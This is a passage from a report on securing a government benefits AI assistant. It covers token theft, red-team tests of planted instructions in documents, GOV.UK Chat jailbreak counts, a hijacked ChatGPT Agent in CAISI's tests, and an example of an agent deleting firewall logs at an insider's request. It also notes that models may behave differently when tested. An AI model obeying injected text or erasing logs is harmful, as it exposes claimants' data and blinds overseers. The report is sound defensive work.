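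Larsen and colleagues recommend scanning for forgotten keys with tools such as TruffleHog, which criminals also use. Anthropic describes a French-speaking operator who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, took them apart and ran TruffleHog on the contents. Anyone who downloads a government app can do the same, so the benefits agency's app must not contain a key to the model or to the claims API.

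The Drift attackers searched support cases, which suggests also scanning the helpdesk's tickets and the assistant's stored conversations. Amazon's long-term keys all begin with the same four letters, so both the agency's filter and a thief can find them easily. Claimants' passwords have no such pattern, so the chat page can warn people not to type them, and a short retention period limits how many build up.

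### How long a stolen token lasts

Suppose a thief steals a token for the benefits agency's service account the moment it is issued and copies 10 claims a second. The table shows how many claims they can copy before the token expires.

| Token lasts | Claims copied | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9,000 | 0.45% |
| 1 hour | 36,000 | 1.8% |
| 8 hours | 288,000 | 14.4% |
| 24 hours | 864,000 | 43.2% |
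| No expiry | 2,000,000, in about 2.3 days | 100% |

Exposing 9,000 claims would still be a serious breach. A token for one signed-in claimant would expose only one claim, however long the token lasted, so short lifetimes matter most for the service accounts that an agency cannot yet replace.

Short lifetimes limit the damage only from a stolen access token. A thief who has the refresh token, or the permanent key that the software uses to request new tokens, can request another access token every 15 minutes. The permanent credential therefore needs stronger protection, preferably in hardware that can use a key without revealing it.

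An agency can also tie a token to the program or device that received it. An OAuth extension called DPoP, published in 2023, does this with a pair of cryptographic keys, much like a passkey's. The authorisation server writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token. For each request, the program signs a short proof with the private key. The API refuses the request if the proof does not match the fingerprint, so somebody who copies only the token cannot use it.

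With tokens of this kind, the Drift attackers would also have needed Drift's private key, though Salesforce would have had to support the scheme. An intruder who takes over the server can still make requests from it, but only while they have access.

Restricting network addresses is a cruder version of the same idea. Google published 20 addresses from the Drift theft, and 18 of them were exits from Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. A Salesforce customer that accepted Drift's token only from Salesloft's known servers would have rejected requests from those addresses.

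### Sign-in for staff and administrators

Passkeys leave a person nothing to read out to a fraudster. They are easier to introduce for staff than for the public because the agency issues staff devices and can replace a lost one in person. The administrator account is the obvious place to start, since it has few users and a thief could use it to reach every claimant.

Passkeys do not stop every kind of phishing. Anthropic found the Russian-linked group abusing a legitimate sign-in method meant for devices such as televisions, which are awkward to type on. The device shows a short code, and the user enters it on a phone or computer and signs in there. In the attack, the attackers start the process on their own machine and persuade an official to enter the code. The official signs in on the genuine website, where a passkey works normally, and the attackers' machine receives the tokens. The group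 obtained email from at least eight organisations in this campaign, including a national prosecutor's office. Agencies can usually turn this method off for anyone who doesn't need it.

To keep its access, the same group registered its own devices with the organisations it had broken into. Changing the official's password would not necessarily remove such a device, so staff also have to check the list of registered devices and cancel any active sessions.

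### Rotation

Rotation means replacing a credential on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects theft. Many organisations rotate keys every 90 days, so a key stolen at a random moment would work for about 45 more days on average. The thief in the example needs 2.3 days, so rotation does little against someone who acts at once.

Replacing keys works better against thieves who wait before using them. The Drift attackers had access to GitHub from March to June and queried customers' data in August. If they got into Amazon with keys they found in GitHub, replacing those keys in July might have shut them out, unless they had already used the old ones to get access elsewhere.

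Replacing keys every few months also gives staff practice for an emergency. They learn which programs depend on each key, and they usually arrange for the old and new keys to overlap briefly so that nothing breaks. If they had never replaced a key, they would have to work this out during the emergency.

### Supplier inventories and rapid revocation

Google advised Drift customers to review every connection to the product, cancel and replace its credentials, and search the connected systems for signs of intrusion. An organisation can do this quickly only if it already has a list of these connections. For each supplier, a useful inventory records which systems the product connects to, what it may read or change, where the supplier keeps the tokens, and who at the agency can cancel them. It also needs to include trial products and connections that individual employees approved, because people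 forget these.

Making the list usually shows that some connections have more access than they use. If the benefits agency bought a chat product like Drift, the supplier might ask for permission to read whole claims when it needs to know only whether a person has one. The agency could build a small API that returns only that fact. A thief who later broke into the supplier's systems would still learn who claims benefits, which is sensitive, but would get no addresses or bank details.

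A contract can require a supplier to report a theft within hours and to store each customer's tokens separately. But the supplier can't report a theft it hasn't noticed, so the agency also needs to be able to cancel the tokens itself.

A cancelled token may keep working until it expires, because the claims API checks signed tokens itself without contacting the server that issued them. With a 15-minute lifetime, the delay exposes at most 9,000 claims at the thief's speed. For longer-lived tokens, the API has to check a list of cancelled ones.

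People usually react more slowly than software. A thief who started copying at 5 p.m. on a Friday with a permanent key would have all 2 million claims shortly after midnight on Sunday night, before anyone came back to work. The agency needs somebody on call who has the authority to cancel the key without anyone else's approval, and who won't hesitate for fear of shutting down the whole assistant. If the assistant can fall back to searching public guidance, it can still answer the six in ten messages that are general questions, and a false alarm would only make the other claimants wait a few hours.

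## Testing before launch, watching afterwards and responding

The agency has to attack its own benefits assistant before launch, because it can't know whether the permission checks, waiting periods and process for cancelling keys work until it has tried them. It also has to keep watching the service afterwards, because an on-call officer can cancel a stolen key only if the agency has noticed the theft.

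### Testing the whole service

In the simplest kind of red-teaming, testers type hostile text and record the model's answers. Under the British government's testing framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, departments have to evaluate the model and also test the system around it, including its data flows and connections to other systems.

In July 2025, a US government body found a security problem in ChatGPT Agent that separate tests of the model and the software would probably have missed. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was testing the OpenAI product, which operates websites for its user. It found two flaws in the ordinary software, but other protections seemed to make them useless to an attacker. CAISI's team then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the model, and the combination worked about half the time. According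 to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a sophisticated attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

The benefits agency can make a copy of its service, fill it with invented claimants and give testers these jobs.

| Test | What the tester does | What counts as a pass |
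|---|---|---|
| Hostile documents | Plants instructions and false figures in employers' comments, letters, file properties and guidance pages | The planted text causes no tool call, message or outgoing web request, and software catches figures that conflict with the record |
| Other people's record numbers | Signs in as one claimant and asks for another's claim through the chat, the API and stored conversations | Every route refuses |
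| False identities | Claims to have lost a phone and asks for a new email address or bank account, by chat, phone and email | Nothing changes without the full identity check |
| Revoked tokens | Cancels a token halfway through a conversation, then asks another question about the claim | The claims API refuses within 15 minutes, the token's lifetime |
| Altered history | Sends the server a false earlier message or a false tool result | The server ignores it and uses its own copy |

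Testers need to check what the system did as well as what the assistant replied, because the reply alone would not have revealed the EchoLeak theft.

The agency can test containment without fooling the model, by replacing it with a short program that requests whatever testers choose, such as a stranger's claim, a message to an outside address or a tool the assistant is not supposed to have. If the surrounding software refuses these requests, it will refuse the same requests from the real model, however cleverly an attacker words the injected text. The test is also easy to repeat after every update.

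The revoked-token test detects a common shortcut, in which a system checks permission once at startup and reuses the result. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, gives the example of a customer-support system that works this way. An attacker who takes over one of its components can keep using an old approval to reach account functions.

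Those agencies also point out that a model can respond differently to the same prompt and may behave differently when it is being tested. Testers therefore need to run each attack many times, in conditions that resemble the live service.

Test results also stop being reliable when the system changes, so a new model, system prompt, tool or supplier is a reason to run the tests again. In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association suspended its chatbot, Tessa, because it gave harmful dieting advice after a move to generative AI. NCSC-IE attributes the failure to too little testing and risk assessment after the update.

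### What GDS has published about GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat has one of the better-documented testing programmes of any government assistant. Two other government bodies helped the Government Digital Service (GDS) attack the assistant in tests: the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which builds AI tools for the public sector, and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI. According to GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), red teams also advised on the assistant's two guardrails. One blocks unsuitable questions before the model answers, and the other checks the draft answer. An IT Health Check, a security test completed in September 2025, also covered jailbreaking.

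Before a pilot in November 2024, GDS disclosed that internal testing had produced jailbreaks and that it had strengthened the guardrails in response. It told users that further jailbreaks were still possible (DSIT).

The Government Digital Service reported that users made 508 jailbreak attempts during the two public pilots and that the guardrails stopped all of them. That is about one attempt for every 52 questions. A minister, Baroness Lloyd, gave Parliament the same result for the October 2025 pilot and said that Anthropic had also helped with the guardrails and red-teaming (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

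None of these accounts explains how GDS recognised an attempt. In the web pilot, staff scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand, under 5% of the 23,838 questions. If the software that blocked attacks also counted them, any attack it failed to recognise would be missing from both figures. GDS has other automated checks, so this may not have happened, but "all 508" includes only the attempts that staff or software detected.

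The accounts also leave out how many attacks the red teams tried, how many worked before the fixes, and whether the testers had time to adapt. Publishing the wording of successful attacks would help attackers, but the totals would help them very little and would let other departments judge the result.

After launch, software tracks live conversations and flags possible safety or quality problems for people to review. GDS used the quiet launch partly to see whether its safety measures worked in real use. It has said performance matched the pilot, but has not said how many alarms there have been or how long staff take to respond.

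Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, and GDS is considering showing the beginning of an answer while the model writes the rest. This change would need new testing and a redesign of some guardrails, because a filter that checks a finished draft would run after users had already seen part of the answer.

These results are good evidence for a guidance assistant but much weaker evidence for an account assistant, because the attempts GDS counted were jailbreaks and GOV.UK Chat has no personal records to steal.

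### What a clean test proves

Suppose a red team makes 3,000 independent attempts to manipulate the benefits assistant and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance that all 3,000 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so 0.1% is the 95% upper limit on the success rate. When no attempt succeeds, dividing three by the number of attempts approximates this limit.

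In the earlier example, the benefits assistant faced 1,000 attacks a month. If that rises to 5,000, or 0.5% of its million monthly messages, a 0.1% attack success rate would mean five successful attacks a month, even if every attack failed in testing. Five is the pessimistic end of the range, and the table lists some lower rates.

| True success rate | Chance that all 3,000 test attempts fail | Expected successes in 5,000 real attacks |
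|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 5 |
| 0.05% | 22% | 2.5 |
| 0.02% | 55% | 1 |
| 0.01% | 74% | 0.5 |

For GOV.UK Chat's 508 blocked attempts the upper limit is about 0.6%, assuming that the attempts were independent and that GDS noticed any successes.

Independent test attempts are hard to produce. If the 3,000 attempts were 30 basic attacks reworded 100 times each, they might provide little more evidence than 30 attempts. The upper limit on the success rate would then be 9.5%, or 475 successes a month. Real attackers also adapt, as Nasr and colleagues did against the published defences, so the calculation applies only to attackers who resemble the testers.

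The claims API uses fixed code to decide who can open a claim. If testers have covered every route, a failed attempt to open a stranger's claim is therefore much stronger evidence of security than a failed attack on the model or its filters.

When Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, its testers could see internal material, and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans abusive accounts. The testers reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards during the testing. By the end, testers could still find attacks that got past all the safeguards, but developing one set off many alarms. OpenAI concluded that monitoring would probably catch a real attacker while they were developing an attack, but an agency gets this benefit only if someone checks the alarms.

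### Why most alarms are false

Give the benefits agency a detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags only 2% of everything else. Both figures sound good.

| | Messages a month | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 5,000 | 4,750 |
| Other messages | 995,000 | 19,900 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 24,650 |

Only 19% of the alarms are real, and the detector still misses 250 attacks. Staff would face about 820 alarms a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take more than 2,000 hours a month, the work of about 15 full-time employees. Those employees would spend most of their day dismissing false alarms, and would start to dismiss real ones too.

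Even if the detector caught 99% of attacks, the share of alarms that are real would rise only to 20%. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless messages instead of 2%, there would be 995 false alarms and 83% of alarms would be real. A buyer should therefore ask about false alarms on ordinary claimants' messages before asking about the detection rate.

Staff can also look for people with repeated flags instead of reviewing single messages. Suppose 200,000 claimants send five messages each in a month, and staff review only those with at least three flagged messages. If false alarms were independent, about 16 honest claimants would reach that threshold. The real number would be higher, because a claimant whose way of writing triggers the filter once will probably trigger it again. The method misses attackers who succeed on the first try, and it does not cover text planted in documents.

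The most useful alarms come from events that should never happen, such as the claims API receiving a token issued for another service or the assistant requesting a tool that is not on its list. The agency can also create decoy claims that belong to nobody and call the officer on duty about any attempt to open one.

This kind of check could have caught the Instagram takeovers early. Meta took 45 days to notice that its recovery tool was sending password links to unregistered addresses. The tool should never have sent such links, yet the upper estimate of 20,225 affected users averages about 450 a day.

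### The probing of Diia.AI

Ukraine's ministry noticed the attacks on Diia.AI because there were so many. dev.ua quotes Bornyakov as saying that "a very large part" of the assistant's more than 6 million requests on the web portal were hostile. The ministry added another layer of protection, and the attempts have since eased. Bornyakov did not say how many attacks there were, whether any succeeded or what the new layer does. His examples of hostile messages included "Give me this" and "Tell me about that", which might also come from curious users.

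Even the total is uncertain. According to Glavnoe's *Ukraine launches Diia.AI, the world's first national AI agent for public services* (2026), Bornyakov said at another event that more than 350,000 users had sent around 2 million messages. The other report gives 350,000 as the number of documents issued, so one outlet may have confused the two. That would also help explain why the certificate count did not fit the ministry's earlier figures.

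The forecast from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation fits the lower total better. In *Our goal is to launch AI in the Diia app*, the ministry's AI specialist Dmytro Ovcharenko had expected 150,000 requests a month on the portal and already foresaw 300,000. The higher rate would give 2.4 million over eight months. Many attacks could explain the gap between that and 6 million, but so could a different way of counting, for example if one message triggers several requests.

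Heavy probing also makes a detector look better than it is. If half of all messages were attacks, 98% of the alarms from the benefits agency's detector would be correct. Once attacks fell back to 0.5% of messages, only 19% would be. An agency that sets its staffing and thresholds during a wave of attacks therefore needs to revisit both afterwards.

The ministry probably noticed its attack sooner than Meta did because Diia.AI's attackers were noisy, while Instagram's made short, polite requests. A similarly quiet attack on Diia.AI would be a fraudster signing in as somebody else and asking for one income certificate, and the ministry has given no evidence that it would notice this.

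Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said the country had delayed some AI projects after red teams exposed vulnerabilities, according to The Record's *Ukraine’s digital chief pushes for AI-first state amid war and cyberthreats*. He did not name the projects, but the delays show that the ministry uses its test results, which a report of a clean test could not show.

### What to log, and for how long

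After an alarm, investigators need to know who did what, through which program, and what it returned. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *General AI security for organisations* advises recording who used the AI tool and asking suppliers what they log about prompts, retrieved sources and tool actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend logging changes to identities and permissions. A useful log for the benefits assistant would contain the following.

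| Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The claimant's account and the program acting for it | Did she open the claim, or did the assistant? |
| Each tool call, its inputs and whether the software allowed it | What did the attacker try, and what worked? |
| The identifier of every claim and passage returned | Whose data got out, and which document carried the hostile text? |
| The versions of the model, system prompt and tool list | Did a recent change cause the problem? |
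| Sign-ins, new tokens and changes to permissions | How did the intruder get in? |
| Staff access to stored conversations | Did somebody inside the agency read them without a reason? |

None of these entries needs to include the text of a conversation. This matters because the conversation store is itself a target, with claimants' illnesses, debts and addresses in one searchable place. The log should also contain an identifier for each token instead of the token itself, which a thief who reads the log could use.

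The agency can then keep the two for different periods. Deleting conversations after 90 days instead of 12 months would shrink the store from 12 million claimants' messages to about 3 million. According to Which?, GOV.UK Chat currently shows users 90 days of history but keeps its logs for 12 months for cyber security and product development.

Early deletion can destroy evidence. OpenAI told Services Australia about the Medicare intrusion 12 weeks after it happened, just inside a 90-day retention limit. The attackers who stole Drift's tokens had entered the supplier's systems months before the theft. The log without conversation text would do much less harm if stolen, so the agency can reasonably keep it for a year or more. Investigators can also preserve individual conversations linked to an incident.

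An intruder will try to alter the logs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an AI agent that installs security updates and has permission to change files across a company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them. In the benefits assistant, the software that runs the tool calls should write the log to a separate system, where neither the model nor the service account can change it.

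NCSC-IE warns about logs and outputs left undeleted when an AI system closes, so the agency needs to plan their deletion along with the shutdown.

### The first hours after an alarm

Suppose somebody opens a decoy claim at the benefits agency on a Tuesday afternoon. The officer on call works through these steps:

1. Switch off the tool that reads claims, and leave the guidance search running. The switch has to be in the software that runs tool calls, not in the system prompt.
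2. Cancel the permanent keys and refresh tokens first, then the access tokens issued from them, and end any open sessions.
3. Copy the logs before anyone restarts a server or restores an older version.
4. Restore the last trusted version of the system prompt and tools, then search the guidance index and any stored memory for planted text. The report summarised by Help Net Security warns that injected text can stay in such stores and affect later users.
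5. Use the record identifiers in the log to work out whose claims left the system.
6. Repeat the attack against the repaired service, then switch the tool on again for a small share of claimants.

Each step is ordinary engineering, but someone has to build it in advance. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended controls including live monitoring, alerts and ways to interrupt or halt an agent. An untested off switch may shut down the whole assistant, or nothing. A drill on a Friday evening would show whether the switch works and whether staff can be reached outside office hours.

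### Telling citizens and regulators

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives an organisation 72 hours from becoming aware of a personal data breach to tell the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected without undue delay. Britain kept the same rules when it left the EU. Weekends count towards the 72 hours, so an agency that learns of a theft at 5 p.m. on a Friday has until 5 p.m. on Monday. The first report can be incomplete, so the agency doesn't need to wait until it has confirmed the name of everyone affected.

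NIS2, the EU's law on the cyber security of essential services, requires the organisations it covers to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Each EU country has to write NIS2 into its own law, and Ireland had not yet done so when NCSC-IE published its assessment.

The agency should write to claimants using contact details recorded before the incident. The letter should say what the attacker saw or altered and what the agency has already done. It should not contain a link asking for bank details, since criminals will soon send imitations that do. Staff should first phone anyone who cannot wait for a letter, such as a person hiding from a violent partner if the stolen claims include their address.

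Reports also have to reach the agency. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare site went unread for almost 36 hours, which would use up almost half of a 72-hour deadline if the clock started when the message arrived.

### What official guidance recommends, and what is binding

Most of the guidance written specifically for AI security is advice, while most of the binding rules are older or broader laws.

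| Document | Main recommendations for testing and response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland's AI risk assessment (2026) | Set up governance before deployment, list the assets at risk, add AI to existing incident plans | Advice, next to binding EU law |
| UK AI Playbook (2025) | Test fully before deployment, check the live tool regularly, let users report problems | Guidance that includes some requirements for departments |
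| UK code of practice for AI security (2025) | Meet baseline security requirements written for AI | Voluntary |
| Joint guidance on AI agents (2026) | Use agents only for low-risk tasks, extend their access in stages, test incident plans, keep the ability to roll back | Advice |

The *AI Playbook* (UK Government, 2025) states that services "must" comply with the government's Secure by Design principles and Cyber Security Standard, but uses the weaker "should" for fully testing an AI product before deployment. Central departments also have to publish a record of certain algorithmic tools, and much of what outsiders know about GOV.UK Chat's security comes from its record. The government set these requirements for itself, so a claimant could not necessarily enforce them in court. The UK Government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, though the government wrote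 it as a starting point for an international standard.

Ireland's assessment lists the laws that bind its public bodies: the GDPR, NIS2 once Ireland has written it into national law, and the EU's AI Act. The Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate cyber security throughout their lives. Systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for benefits count as high-risk, so the Act's requirement would probably cover an assistant that proposes whether to approve an aid application, but not one that only explains a payment. NCSC-IE also found that few organisations had monitoring designed for AI, but only 12 of the 77 people it surveyed replied, so this is weak evidence about the Irish public sector.

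The strictest advice comes from the allied agencies, in guidance that CISA (2026), the American cyber security agency, released on 1 May. They recommend using AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that rules out an assistant that chooses when to open a benefits claim, and it is hard to reconcile with the British government's plans for AI that acts on a user's behalf. The benefits assistant can follow the advice more closely if fixed software decides which claim to fetch and the model only explains the result. Its data is still sensitive, so the agency running it would need to record why it accepts the remaining risk.

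The allied guidance also lists many controls without ranking them or measuring how well they work. It puts cancelling a token, a proven technique, alongside newer ideas such as scoring an agent's reputation or having several agents vote on an action. An agency with a small team would do best to start with least privilege, logging and an off switch that works.

The law firm Crowell & Moring expects compliance demands to grow and advises organisations to keep records of how they reduced the risks (*American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*, 2026). The firm sells such advice, but the records cost little and an auditor will ask for them anyway.

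### Conditions for launch

An agency should launch an assistant that can open personal records only when all of these are true:

1. Testers signed in as one person cannot open another person's record by any route, even with the model replaced by a program that requests it.
2. Testers posing as a claimant cannot change contact or bank details through the chat, the phone line, email or staff.
3. Every system behind the assistant refuses a cancelled token within a time the agency has measured.
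4. Independent testers have attacked the complete service, including its documents, with time to adapt, and the agency has recorded how many attempts they made and how many succeeded.
5. The agency can accept the harm if attacks succeed at the upper limit of that test.
6. Staff can review every alarm on a normal day, and someone with authority to act is on call at all other times.
7. That person has switched off each tool and cancelled each key in a drill.
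8. The logs identify every record the assistant opened, the assistant cannot alter them, and conversations have a deletion date.
9. The agency has drafted its notices to regulators and citizens and knows the deadlines.
10. The agency repeats the relevant tests before it changes the model, the system prompt, a tool or a supplier.
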